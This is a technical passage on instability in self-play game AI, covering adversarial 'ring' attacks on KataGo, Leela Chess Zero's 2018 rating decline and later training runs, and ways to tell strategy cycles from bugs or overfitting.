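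In another case, KataGo's main networks seriously misjudged many positions on the 9×9 board, so the project trained a separate network on a varied collection of these positions for several months. The project warns users that this network "will have forgotten" how to judge other board sizes. No published match confirms this prediction, but it is reasonable because the extra training included no other size.

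### The ring attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) revealed the most serious weakness. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Like AlphaStar's main exploiters, it was trained to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of an opponent that kept learning. It induced KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. Go players call such a ring a cyclic group because of its shape, and the term is unrelated to strategy cycles.

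The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. But it otherwise played so poorly that it lost to human amateurs. KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so the three form an intransitive triple. The attacker took no part in KataGo's training, so the triple is not evidence of a strategy cycle. It would be evidence of forgetting only if an earlier KataGo network could beat the attacker. The same attack worked to some extent against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other programs, so all of them probably had the weakness from the start.

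From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. It added more positions as players online found other forms of the weakness, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, some of whom had worked with Wang earlier in the same project, tested how well these repairs held up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often attackers beat KataGo networks from different dates. A "retrained" attacker is an earlier one trained further against a repaired network.

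| KataGo network | Attacker | Lines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Same attacker that scored 65% | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Same "gift" attacker | 512 | 0% |
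| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Newly retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on. In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network, and by May those attackers hardly won a game. But after each repair, researchers could train another successful attacker with a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, 9% for the one that beat the May 2024 network.

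Most of the new attacks also exploited ring-shaped groups, with different shapes inside the ring. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Wu found that earlier KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this attack led to, so even that weakness was probably old. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network also beat earlier ones. As far as these matches show, then, KataGo had never learned a general defence, rather than learning one and losing it.

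KataGo still plays games from the chosen positions, so nobody has tested whether the defence would fade without those games, though the 9×9 network is evidence that it might.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to make a network robust by training attackers and defenders in turn. They began with the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new defender.

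With 256 lines per move, each defender soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, but rarely 100%. The next attacker usually learned to beat that defender, at least when the defender searched little. The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against deeper searches, but the ninth beat the final defender and every earlier one. It won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 lines per move, and 42% at 65,536.

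All nine attackers targeted ring-shaped groups, but some features of their play disappeared and later returned. The attacker's group inside the ring was very large in round 2, small in rounds 4 to 6, and small again in round 9 after two rounds with more complicated shapes. Given a modest amount of search, the defenders generally kept beating all the earlier attackers, so this only slightly resembles a strategy cycle, in which an old attack would start winning again. Tseng and colleagues attribute the defenders' continued success partly to their store of training games, which happened to be large enough to keep games from every earlier round.

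The attackers had no such help, because their old games dropped out of the store during each round. They could still usually beat the earlier defenders. If the attackers had only been switching between equally good tricks, some of those defenders should have been able to stop them.

The final defender also played two other attackers, which had been trained without seeing any of the intermediate defenders. They won 81% and 91% of games when it searched 512 lines per move, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. Training in rounds had made the network considerably harder for these two to beat when it searched deeply. Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282 for the defences.

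The final defender became more robust but weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 lines per move, the unrepaired June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defender, a lead of about 115 Elo points. This is a regression against the June network, but the win rate against the original attacker rose from 3% to nearly 100%. In a weighted average of results against these two opponents, the defender would count as weaker only if the June network had more than 85% of the weight, assuming the defender wins 97% of its games against the attacker.

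Training against attackers may not have caused all of the defenders' loss of ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues also trained them under a single set of Go rules and turned off many of KataGo's usual self-play settings to simplify the work. A control network trained the same way but without attackers would have separated the effect of these changes from the effect of the attackers. KataGo's developer used far fewer special games to repair the program and was less willing to give up ordinary strength.

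### Looking for the cause

Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. The transformer reached roughly the level of the best human players when it searched 32,768 lines per move. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 lines per move. After further training, an attacker won 78% of games when the transformer searched 65,536.

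The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although convolution may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never have its errors in judging groups exposed, because its opponent makes the same errors. Their experiment does not establish this, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Showing that self-play is responsible would require a program of similar strength trained in another way, such as against a varied league of opponents.

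KataGo has continued to improve, and on 8 April 2026 the project announced a new large network, contributed by hzy and ZhiziGo, which it described as very strong. No one appears to have published a test of this network against a newly trained attacker, so the May 2024 network remains the latest whose resistance outsiders have measured. Given the result with the transformer, KataGo's adoption of transformers in 2026 is unlikely to remove the weakness without further repairs.

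## The 2018 rating decline and later restarts of Leela Chess Zero

In May 2018, Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero, began to weaken. Its self-play Elo swung from network 253 onward and then kept falling. A self-play rating can rise without real progress, but a long fall is harder to dismiss because it means new networks are losing to the ones just before them.

Leela Chess Zero's developers listed possible causes of the rating decline, along with fixes, in *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018). They suspected faulty inputs, the learning rate, the search settings, poor separation of test and training data, and overuse of the same games.

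### The queen that Leela would not take

Testers traced one symptom to before network 253. In the forum thread *Lczero stalled in progress?* (Flesher, 2018), they describe a position in which White can simply capture the black queen. Network 242 gave the capture a probability of 91.7%, and the next three networks gave it 17.8%, 14.4% and 0.8%. The project was producing about six networks a day, so the change took about half a day.

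A probability that low can keep the search from trying a move. In the search formula given earlier, an untried move gets a bonus of $c\,P\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}$, where *c* is an exploration constant. KataGo sets it to 1.1, and Leela Chess Zero had just lowered it to 0.6. After 800 simulated lines, the bonus for the queen capture would be 0.6 × 0.0083 × 28.3, or about 0.14, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the program's provisional value for the capture was more than about 0.14 below the score of the best-looking move, the search never tried it.

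The network still found the queen capture when testers entered only the current position. It normally also receives the preceding positions, so these were somehow causing the error. A strategy cycle is an unlikely explanation, because failing to take a free queen does not counter any sensible style of play.

### Inputs, learning rate and search

Leela's network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. One plane counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw once that count reaches fifty for each side. Another plane contains only ones, which helps the network locate the edges of the board. The training program filled in both planes but the playing program left them empty, so the network learned to use information that it never received in games.

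The counter could do particular harm because it ran from 0 to 99, while every other plane contained only zeros and ones. For example, if a parameter attached to the counter is 0.05 and the counter is at 40, the counter adds 2.0 to a sum inside the network during training but nothing during play. The team also found that this plane's parameters were much larger on average than those for the other planes, and could not explain why.

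Version 0.10 of the program restored both inputs at around network 271. The rating jumped for one training session and then fell again. The timing was already evidence against the missing inputs as the cause, because the fault had been in the code since version 0.5, well before the decline. The fault also cannot explain why the network found the queen capture only without the earlier moves, since the playing program left out both inputs with or without those moves.

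The team then cut one learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the other from 0.0005 to 0.0001. This helped for a few training sessions before the rating started to drop again.

The search settings fit the timing better. Version 0.8 lowered the exploration constant from 0.85 to 0.6, and a user in Flesher's thread dated both that release and the start of the trouble to 3 May. A lower constant makes the search concentrate on moves the policy already favours, so self-play games become more alike. But the developers had not reversed this change when the rating recovered, so the lower constant alone could not have kept the rating falling. They also turned off a rule that gave untried moves a reduced provisional value in training games, but recorded no separate effect.

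Poor separation of test and training data would make overfitting harder to detect, though it would not make a network weaker. The usual sign of overfitting is that a network predicts its training positions much better than positions it has not seen. If the test set contains games used in training, a network that has memorised their results will score well on both sets.

### Fourteen uses of every position

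The remaining suspect was oversampling, the use of each training position many more times than intended. The project's arithmetic was simple. Volunteers produced about 160,000 games a day, with an average of 135 positions each:

$$160{,}000 \times 135 = 21.6 \text{ million new positions a day.}$$

Each new network took 50,000 training steps with 1,024 positions per step, or 51.2 million positions. At six networks a day, training drew

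$$6 \times 51.2 \text{ million} = 307.2 \text{ million positions a day.}$$

Dividing the second number by the first shows that each position was used 14.2 times on average. The team's target was one or slightly less. ELF OpenGo had trained less well when it produced far fewer than 10 new games per batch of 2,048 positions, and Leela Chess Zero was producing only about one new game per 2,048 positions.

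The value estimate was especially prone to overfitting. The search produces a separate policy target for each position, but all 135 positions in a game share the same result. Training therefore used each game's result about 1,920 times, so the network could reduce its error by recognising individual games instead of learning who was winning.

Producing networks less often was the most practical way to reduce the reuse of positions. Training one network a day would still have used each position about 2.4 times. To use each position only once, the project needed to wait for about 379,000 new games, or a little over two days, before training each network.

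### How the team ranked the causes

While working on a permanent fix, the developers reduced the weight of the value term, $(z - v)^2$, in the loss to 0.25. They made this change around network 287, and the self-play rating immediately started to rise.

| Change | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs restored (about network 271) | Jumped for one training session, then fell |
| Learning rates cut | Improved for a few sessions, then fell |
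| Value weight cut to 0.25 (about network 287) | Rose; still rising after four sessions |
| Exploration constant lowered to 0.6 (version 0.8) | Not reversed |

Leela Chess Zero's developers concluded that overfitting was the largest factor, ahead of the input faults and the search settings. They based this conclusion on this sequence, training graphs and the network's outputs.

The sequence alone is weak evidence. At six networks a day, less than three days separated the input repair from the new value weight. Both earlier repairs had also brought short recoveries, and when the team recorded four good sessions on 14 May, the latest recovery had lasted less than a day. The input repair may also have needed more time to take effect. Volunteers would have produced about 430,000 games between networks 271 and 287, and any older games still in the replay buffer came from networks that had played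 without the two inputs.

Reducing the value weight did not change how many times each position was used in training. It would limit the damage from almost any fault in the value estimate, including one caused by bad inputs. The recovery is therefore better evidence that the value estimate was faulty than that oversampling caused the fault. The developers could have tested oversampling directly by training two networks on the same stored games, one using each position 14 times and the other once, but they reported no such comparison.

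Oversampling does not explain why the decline started when it did, either. In *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems*, a volunteer later suggested that the network had been overfitting for a long time while still gaining strength, and that the lower exploration constant, on top of earlier changes, started the decline. This is plausible, since a network that relies on memorization should do worse when its games become less varied. In this account, the search setting triggered the decline, but overfitting was the underlying cause.

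### Whether to roll back

The developers debated whether to return to an earlier network, which one to choose, and whether to discard the games played since. One of them, Error323, proposed going back to the last strong network with a sound value estimate, scaling the counter to match the other inputs, matching AlphaZero's sampling rate, and filling the buffer with games from version 0.10 before resuming training.

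Volunteers had produced roughly 2.5 million games since 3 May, at 160,000 a day. Discarding them would have wasted a lot of computing time, but keeping them meant training on games played by damaged networks.

On 19 May, the developer crem announced that there would be no rollback. The team would separate test and training data properly, and would train a new network only after 100,000 to 500,000 new games. If training sessions stayed the same length, each position would still be used 3.8 times at the lower figure and 0.76 times at the upper one. Meanwhile, the team planned to train a larger, 20-block network on the existing games and compare it with the old one.

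The run eventually recovered, but not through continued training alone. A project notice quoted in the forum thread *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* (2018) reported in June that the main server had received a network trained on existing games, to address the fifty-move fault. Leela Chess Zero's index of runs lists network 595 as the best of the old main run, which ended at network 601. Given the June change, network 595's strength is weak evidence that reducing the value weight alone had fixed the earlier decline.

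### Test10 and its learning rate

A new run called test10 started from scratch that summer with a 20-block network and a new playing program. Its learning rate stayed at 0.2 for the first 76 networks. In *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, ratings with 100 simulated lines per move rose from 1,860 for network 10005 to 2,601 for network 10055, then fluctuated between 2,610 and 2,646 for the later networks listed there.

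After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the next network scored 2,745, a gain of 115 points. The gain is very unlikely to have come from new knowledge about chess, because so few new games had been added. Large updates had probably kept moving the parameters away from a good solution, and smaller ones let them settle. Large updates may also have caused much of the earlier swinging.

Testers began to suspect a decline after the rating peaked at 2,813 with network 10087. Kai Laskos measured network 10093 at 50 Elo points below 10086, but 200 games were too few to rule out chance. Network 10104 came out 20 points below 10086 and solved 116 of 200 tactical exercises, compared with 126 for 10086. None of these results is convincing on its own.

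The training graphs gave clearer evidence of a problem. The team could now compare the value error on training positions with the error on separate test positions. Dubslow pointed out on 22 July that a gap between the two had opened around network 10010, near the start of the run, and had widened since the learning-rate cut. Whenever new games arrived, the training error jumped and then fell steeply, while the test error seemed to rise during each session, as one would expect if the network was memorising results.

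Dubslow recommended using each position less often. The table compares the rates, with the spring figures per day and the others per network.

| Stage | Positions drawn | New positions | Uses per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, spring 2018 | 307.2 million | 21.6 million | 14.2 |
| Test10, after adopting larger batches | 5.12 million | 5.04 million | 1.02 |
| Test10, after a first reduction | 5.12 million | 6.72 million | 0.76 |
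| Dubslow's proposal | 8.19 million | 16.8 million | 0.49 |

These figures complicate the explanation of the spring decline, because test10 showed signs of overfitting at about one use per position, the level the team had been aiming for. Dubslow argued that neighbouring positions from one game are so similar that using every one of them adds little information. An average test10 game had 84 positions, so even at one use per position, training used each game's result 84 times on average. Dubslow admitted having argued before the analysis that one use was the upper limit, and predicted that the jumps in the training error would shrink within five to ten networks if the rate came down. The analysis was written before this prediction could be checked.

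Test10 did recover. ovi... (2018), in *How to follow test20 experiment*, collected testers' ratings of its best networks at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Best rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,866 | – |
| 0.02 | 3,250 | 384 |
| 0.002 | 3,420 | 170 |
| 0.0002 | 3,488 | 68 |

The graph behind these figures includes only networks that set a new record, so it cannot show the July setback or any other decline, but it does show that the setback was temporary. The developers had changed both the batch size and the sampling rate, and they cut the learning rate twice more, so it is unknown how much of the recovery came from using positions less often.

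### The August restart

On 30 August 2018, the project ended test10 and started test20. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018), test10 had reached its limit and the community had voted to restart as soon as possible.

The restart corrected three bugs. One involved the fifty-move counter, which had also been mishandled in the spring. Leela Chess Zero's blog had reported earlier that month that the counter was stored in the wrong place in the training data, so the networks had trained without it. In the spring, the networks had trained with the counter, but the playing program ignored it. Test10 became very strong despite training without the counter, so its absence does not necessarily stop progress. The spring bug could still have done harm, because omitting an input during play can mislead a network more if the network has learned to use it.

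The second bug was in the cache, which stores the network's outputs so that the program does not have to recalculate them. If two sequences of moves led to the same position, the program could reuse the output from one for the other, even though the output can depend on the earlier moves. The third bug caused the program to miss some threefold repetitions after a pawn had advanced two squares.

The developers also raised the exploration constant from about 1.2 in test10 to 5. They enlarged the batches, changed the form of batch normalisation, adjusted the resignation threshold automatically, and planned to produce about 40 networks a day. With so many changes, they could not have told which one was responsible for a better or worse result. They left out three changes they had promised: averaging the parameters of several snapshots, training several networks in parallel, and storing the parameters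 at lower precision. *Test10 learning rate has been lowered* (crem, 2018) reports that lower precision had weakened existing networks by about 300 Elo points when the developers tried it.

### A run that at first failed to train

Test20 went wrong before self-play began. The team first trained a starting network on games of random moves, and its value error jumped when it should have dropped suddenly. Volunteers' machines stood idle while the developers investigated. They considered going back to test10, but the person in charge of training had an emergency that day.

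The error dropped after more than a day of further training and changes to the settings, but the developers did not identify which change helped. The earlier failure happened on a fixed set of random games, so changing opponents could not have caused it. Network 20057 became the starting point, and network 20058 was the first trained on its self-play games.

Test20 then improved slowly. Testers rated it at around 2,500 after about 12 million games, compared with about 3,100 for test10 at a similar stage. Cutting the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.02 again brought a rapid gain, from 2,491 for network 20460 to 2,887 for network 20520 on one tester's list. A second list, made under different conditions, showed a clear but smaller rise.

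By 17 September, test20 had reached a self-play rating of 4,120, the same as test10 at network 10323, and with fewer games. In outside tests, however, test20 rated only about 3,000, at least 200 points below network 10323, which rated 3,200 to 3,250.

Test20's training graphs also had large spikes. ovi... linked the spikes in the self-play rating to changes in the resignation threshold, while the developers suspected how they had initialized the network's random parameters. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) explains that the developers started test30 in parallel with a different initialization method. A volunteer who followed the graphs described test30's curves as much cleaner, and saw no sign in test20 or test30 of the overfitting gap that had affected test10. But test30 also used a slightly different learning rate for its first few networks, so the comparison did not isolate the effect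 of initialization.

The project had expected test20 to overtake test10 within six or seven weeks. It suspended test20 after 11 weeks, on 16 November. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) says that the exploration constant of 5 "had never really worked".

### Test30 and a rating above 11,000

Test30 had inherited the same constant, along with a technique called policy sharpening, meant to offset the constant's drawbacks. In early December, the developers began varying the settings, and a few days later DeepMind published more details of AlphaZero. The project understood AlphaZero's exploration constant to be 2.4. AlphaZero also treated untried moves as losses, the rule that had helped Minigo so much. After about ten days of experiments, the team concluded that policy sharpening was bad, that AlphaZero's settings were good, and that changing settings during a run made the results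 hard to interpret.

The project's best network still came from test10, which had ended in August, and volunteers were leaving. The developers stopped experimenting and cut the learning rate on 19 December to have a stronger network ready for a computer chess tournament. The network improved at once, and volunteers began to return.

Test30's self-play rating passed 11,000, although Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019) gives 3,400 to 3,500 as a more realistic figure. To reduce this inflation, the project began to compare each network with those one, three and ten places before and after it, and to calculate all the ratings together.

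That corrects for some of the errors that build up when a rating uses only neighbouring networks, but it is a weak test for forgetting. Test30 produced 596 networks in January, or about 19 a day, so a network ten places back was only half a day old. If the latest network had started losing to one from a week earlier, the new rating would not have included that match. On this scale, test30 rose from 3,263 to 3,290 over the month, although some networks were weaker than their predecessors.

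### Two faults in test40

The next main run, test40, began on 8 January 2019. *Test40 update* (killrducky, 2019) describes two problems discovered at the time of the run's second learning-rate cut.

The first involved batch normalisation. After standardising a value $\hat{x}$, the network multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta.$$

The playing program mishandled negative values of $\gamma$. Few networks had negative values before the learning rate was cut, but many then acquired them and lost 100 Elo points or more. From the ratings alone, the lower learning rate might have seemed to be the cause. The project now had an acceptance test, which rejected the affected networks and kept them from generating training games. In the spring of 2018, weakened networks had continued to generate training data for their successors.

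The other problem was that when a pawn could promote either by capturing a piece or by moving straight ahead, the policy put nearly 100% of the probability on the capture. As with the free queen, the near-zero probability of the straight promotion caused the search to overlook it, even when it was the opponent's best reply, and Leela blundered.

The developers first tried to restrain large values of $\gamma$, but this worked slowly. Starting with network 41546, they switched to batch renormalisation, which uses the stored averages to correct the normalisation of each training batch, and the blind spot quickly disappeared. This is better evidence than a rise in the overall rating, because the blind spot was the specific problem the change was meant to fix. killrducky still warned that it was too early to call batch renormalisation a final solution.

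### Rock-paper-scissors as a precaution

Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (June 2019) raised the idea of playing training games between different generations of the network. The post says this would prevent "rock-paper-scissors sequences" and make separate rating matches unnecessary. It lists the idea among possible but unlikely changes and gives no example of three networks that beat one another in a cycle. The list of new features for the next main run did not include it.

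In the June 2018 test runs, network 54 was about 30 points stronger than network 48 in self-play, but scored only 55.5 out of 200 against conventional chess programs, compared with 60 for network 48. Laskos, who ran the matches, noted that the difference was within the margin of error. Even a real difference would not have formed an intransitive triple, because the conventional programs beat both networks overall.

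Laskos also found that networks after number 395 in the old main run did worse on a set of opening positions but better at tactics, which suggests that the program's skills did not all change in the same direction.

### Small tests and later main runs

By 2019, the project was testing ideas on small networks before each main run. One experiment, test53, differed from test52 only in removing random move choices from the endgame. The developers had blamed this randomness for Leela's poor endgame play, and DeepMind had also turned it off later in the game, but test53 was clearly weaker than test52. Because only one setting had changed, this result is easier to interpret than most from the main runs, although a single pair of runs could still differ by chance.

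Small tests did not catch every problem. In test52, the project excluded illegal moves from the policy's training, and the run was about as strong as test51. The project used the same method at the start of test60, its next main run, in July 2019, but had to turn it off after network 60021 because of unspecified "issues", according to *End of era* (crem, 2019). The fault may have appeared only in larger networks, since test60 had 24 blocks instead of 10, or test52's other changes may have hidden it.

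The team had decided in advance to change test60 during training whenever it found an improvement, despite the lesson of test30. Two years later, test60 had plateaued rather than regressed, and users disagreed about whether it was still improving. In *NN-testrun of Lc0 0.27.0 69626 finished* (2021), one user saw no gain after two and a half months and about 1,000 networks, while another cited a gain of 20 Elo.

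Later restarts could begin from a trained network instead of random play. According to Leela Chess Zero's records, the T80 run started on 3 April 2022 from a network that had already trained for about two million steps on games from an earlier run, T79. Volunteers also train separate networks on the stored games. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* says that this usually produces stronger networks and takes one or two weeks, while a self-play run can take up to half a year. Volunteers can try several settings on the same data and skip periods when the games were poor, which avoids some of the difficulty of the 2018 decision about rolling back.

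Some weaknesses lasted through all these runs. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) says the convolutional networks had long missed ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. The project attributes this to convolution, which ELF OpenGo's developers also suspected of causing their program's ladder mistakes. Leela Chess Zero switched to transformers, and the chess-specific design it eventually adopted added more than 100 Elo points.

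## Telling a strategy cycle from a bug or overfitting

When Leela Chess Zero weakened in 2018, its developers did not include a strategy cycle in their list of possible causes. They could not have determined from the falling rating whether it belonged there, because at least seven causes can make a rating fall or cycle.

A fall in rating can come from strategic counter-play, which drives a strategy cycle, but it can also have other causes. A software fault can damage training, play or the rating matches. A network can overfit to recent games, or its learning rate can be so high that each update overshoots a good solution. The network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The game can change, as Dota 2 did, or the fall can be noise in the rating.

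To tell a strategy cycle from a bug or overfitting, developers can compute the full payoff matrix, play checkpoints against outside opponents, repeat the run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training), undo changes one at a time, and search game records for the return of an old tactic.

| Cause | Payoff matrix | Outside opponents | Another seed | Single reversed change | Old tactic |
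|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-play | Rings that follow the order of training | Losses to some styles, gains against others | Cycle recurs, perhaps at other times | Only a change of opponents stops it | Returns and wins |
| Software fault | Faulty checkpoints usually lose to most others | General fall | Recurs while the fault remains | Removing the fault ends the fall; restoring it brings the fall back | No return expected |
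| Overfitting | Later checkpoints lose to earlier ones | General fall, with poor predictions on unseen games | Recurs at the same rate of reuse | Less reuse ends it | No return expected |
| Learning rate too high | Neighbours swing in no fixed order | Swings too | Swings recur at other checkpoints | A lower rate calms them quickly | Comes and goes without regard to results |
| Lost ability to learn | Plateau or slow decline | Plateau or slow decline | Recurs | A fresh network learns more from the same games | No return expected |
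| Change in the game | Break at the date of the change | Fall under the new rules only | Break at the same change | Old rules restore old results | May return with the old rules |
| Noise | Pattern vanishes with more games | Vanishes with more games | Does not recur at the same place | No consistent effect | No link to results |

A matrix of match results needs only saved checkpoints and computing time for the matches. Testing another seed takes far more computing because the whole training run has to be repeated.

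Changes to the game or to what the agent controls can also distort the tests. OpenAI Five's rating curve bent at around 600 petaflop/s-days of training, when the agent took control of Buyback and the game moved to a new version. Berner and colleagues think the bend came partly from rating old agents under the final rules.

Berner and colleagues also ran one of the cleaner tests of overfitting. They trained agents for about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale, changing only how often training reused each piece of data. Using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. But these agents learned slowly instead of getting worse, so the experiment doesn't confirm the Leela Chess Zero developers' belief that oversampling can make a rising rating fall.

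### A bug that produces a ring

Most faults weaken a checkpoint against every opponent, so the matrix shows a weak player and no ring. But a fault that matters only in certain positions can produce a ring.

Suppose checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 in 60% of games, and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 equally often, both through better general play. Checkpoint 3 should then beat checkpoint 1 about 69% of the time. Now suppose a bug makes checkpoint 3 lose every long endgame. If half its games against checkpoint 1 reach such an endgame, but almost none against checkpoint 2 do, its win rate against checkpoint 1 drops to about 35%. The three checkpoints then form an intransitive triple, although none has adopted a counter-strategy.

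If the fault is in the playing program, developers can fix it and replay the matches with the same saved networks. The ring should then disappear without further training. If the network has learned the fault, they can't use this test and have to look at the games to see whether checkpoint 1 won through a plan or because checkpoint 3 blundered.

An agent can also forget how to perform without an opponent. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes controllers trained against adversaries that falsify a wind farm's sensor readings. The controller from the ninth round had largely forgotten how to run the farm when nobody interfered with the sensors. Adding a test without an opponent to a matrix of match results can reveal a loss that has little to do with counter-strategies.

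### The penalty for reaching level 25

A system can beat people and still have a serious bug. In its June 2018 post, OpenAI compared two training runs of its Dota 2 system. One used the code that had beaten amateur teams, and the other used a version with several bugs fixed. The bugs included rare crashes during training and a large negative reward for any hero that reached level 25, then the game's highest level.

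The faulty code had produced a strong team. The 6 June version decisively beat the best team of OpenAI employees, a team from the game's publisher, and a group of spectators ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles. It also won two of its first three games against each of two teams whose members trained together, one amateur and one semi-professional.

The penalty may have caused few losses, because heroes reach level 25 only late in a game and OpenAI Five tended to win quickly. The comparison does not show how much harm this bug did, since OpenAI fixed several bugs at once and the post gives no number for the difference between the runs.

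Self-play was unlikely to expose the penalty. It discouraged heroes on both sides from reaching level 25, so neither side gained an advantage. A payoff matrix of checkpoints from the faulty run could have looked normal. Counting how often heroes stopped just short of level 25 would have been a more direct test.

### Why a successful fix proves little

A developer who finds such a bug during an unrelated decline can easily blame the bug for it. The rating may well rise after the fix anyway, because developers usually step in when results are at their worst. If ten ratings differ only by independent random noise and the latest is the lowest, the next one has a 10 in 11 chance of being higher than the latest, even if nobody changes anything.

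Developers also tend to change several things at once. *SkyNet* (2026) describes agents for games with hidden information whose win rates at first swung between 0.25 and 0.875. The swings stopped after the researchers increased the number of self-play games per training round from 4 to 32, added a pool of opponents and scheduled the amount of search. We can't tell from the recovery whether the cause was overfitting, which more games would fix, or opponent-driven forgetting, which the pool would fix. Noise may also have contributed, since both extremes are multiples of 1/8, which would fit evaluations of only eight or 16 games.

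A larger replay buffer could also help with either overfitting or a strategy cycle, so an improvement after enlarging it doesn't identify the cause. The larger buffer gives the network more varied positions, which reduces overfitting, and keeps more games by older versions, which could preserve defences against their strategies. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small buffers caused high and unstable forgetting in reinforcement learning. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026), which applies AlphaZero's method to an old Nordic board game, a larger buffer made self-play more stable.

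The Tablut run also had a decline that a single reversed change might not explain. After round 75 of 100, its win rate as defender against past checkpoints fell from 70–80% to 52%, while its win rate as attacker rose to 86%. The paper suggests that the rules favour the attacker or that defending is harder to learn. Playing the round-75 defender against the final attackers would show whether the defence got worse or the attacks got better.

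Even when developers change only one thing, testing it with a single seed can mislead them. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a new training signal for GuanDan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. The signal estimated how much each round had changed a team's chance of winning the match. They trained ten pairs of agents from the same starting network, one agent in each pair with the signal and one without, using a different seed for each pair.

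In the first five pairs, the signal raised the win rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. In the next five, it lowered the win rate every time, by an average of 2.8 points. Yet the agent selected from the first group won 57% of 2,000 games against its counterpart, so someone who had trained only that pair would have called the change a success.

Some of the difference between seeds was measurement error. The fourth agent with the signal seemed about eight points better than its counterpart at first, but two points worse when the researchers retested it. They also checked for faults in how they selected checkpoints, the predictor behind the signal and the size of the rewards. None of these explained why the signal helped in some runs and hurt in others.

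Rare failures create the opposite problem, in which an irrelevant change looks like a fix. *GARIP* describes a method that keeps a learner close to a running average of its past policies. In a small two-player game, agents collapsed when the average moved too slowly, but at faster settings only one run in 120 collapsed. A developer who got that run and then made an irrelevant change would almost certainly have seen the next run succeed.

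A more convincing test is to put the suspected fault back and see whether the decline returns. If it returns in runs from several seeds, chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's comparison of training with and without the Divine Rapier came close to this test, but it had only one run of each kind.

### One collapse with two explanations

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) tried to separate ordinary bugs from the effects of opponents. Two agents learned together in a game where they claimed tiles on a 10×10 grid and could lock them permanently. After 84,000 games, the first version won only 26.8% of its games against a player that moved at random.

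Singh found five faults. For example, the program repeated the reward for locking a tile at every later step, so five early locks could earn 50 points, compared with 0.1 for gaining a tile and nothing for winning the game. The program also fed the network unscaled numbers, attributed rewards poorly to early moves, and sometimes identified the wrong winner.

With all five faults fixed, an agent won 73.5% of its games against the random player, a fixed opponent, after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Throughout this decline, it won about half its games against its training partner. It had forgotten how to beat the random player, but its self-play results did not show this regression.

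Singh attributes this to each agent having specialised in beating the other. To correct it, Singh replaced the partner with the random player in 20% of training games. Ten runs with different seeds then averaged 77.1% against the random player, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But these agents had trained against the opponent used to test them, so their recovery does not show that they played well against opponents in general.

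Another run weakens the explanation. Singh kept the random opponent in training but restored one of the five faults, unscaled inputs. The agent won 97–100% of its recent training games but only 12.6% of its test games against the random player. A fifth of its training games had been against that player, so lack of practice could not have made the agent forget how to win. The bug had produced much the same symptom even with the supposed remedy in place, and an undiscovered fault or unstable updates might also explain the original collapse.

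Singh describes the two specialised agents as having reached a Nash equilibrium. But in a fair game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy wins, ignoring ties, at least half its games on average against any opponent. An agent that wins 21.6% of its games against random play is far from equilibrium, unless the extra rewards for tiles and locks had led both agents to stop playing to win.

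The original collapse and the run with unscaled inputs each used a single seed. Singh could also have frozen the partner after 8,000 games to see whether the other agent still collapsed.

### Losses that do not need a faulty network

Clearer evidence of losses caused by the opponent comes from an agent whose network probably did not change. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes TactiCrafter, a Minecraft agent built on a language model, which records what it learns about the game and its opponent. TactiCrafter played three series of 20 consecutive games against a copy of itself in each of two scenarios.

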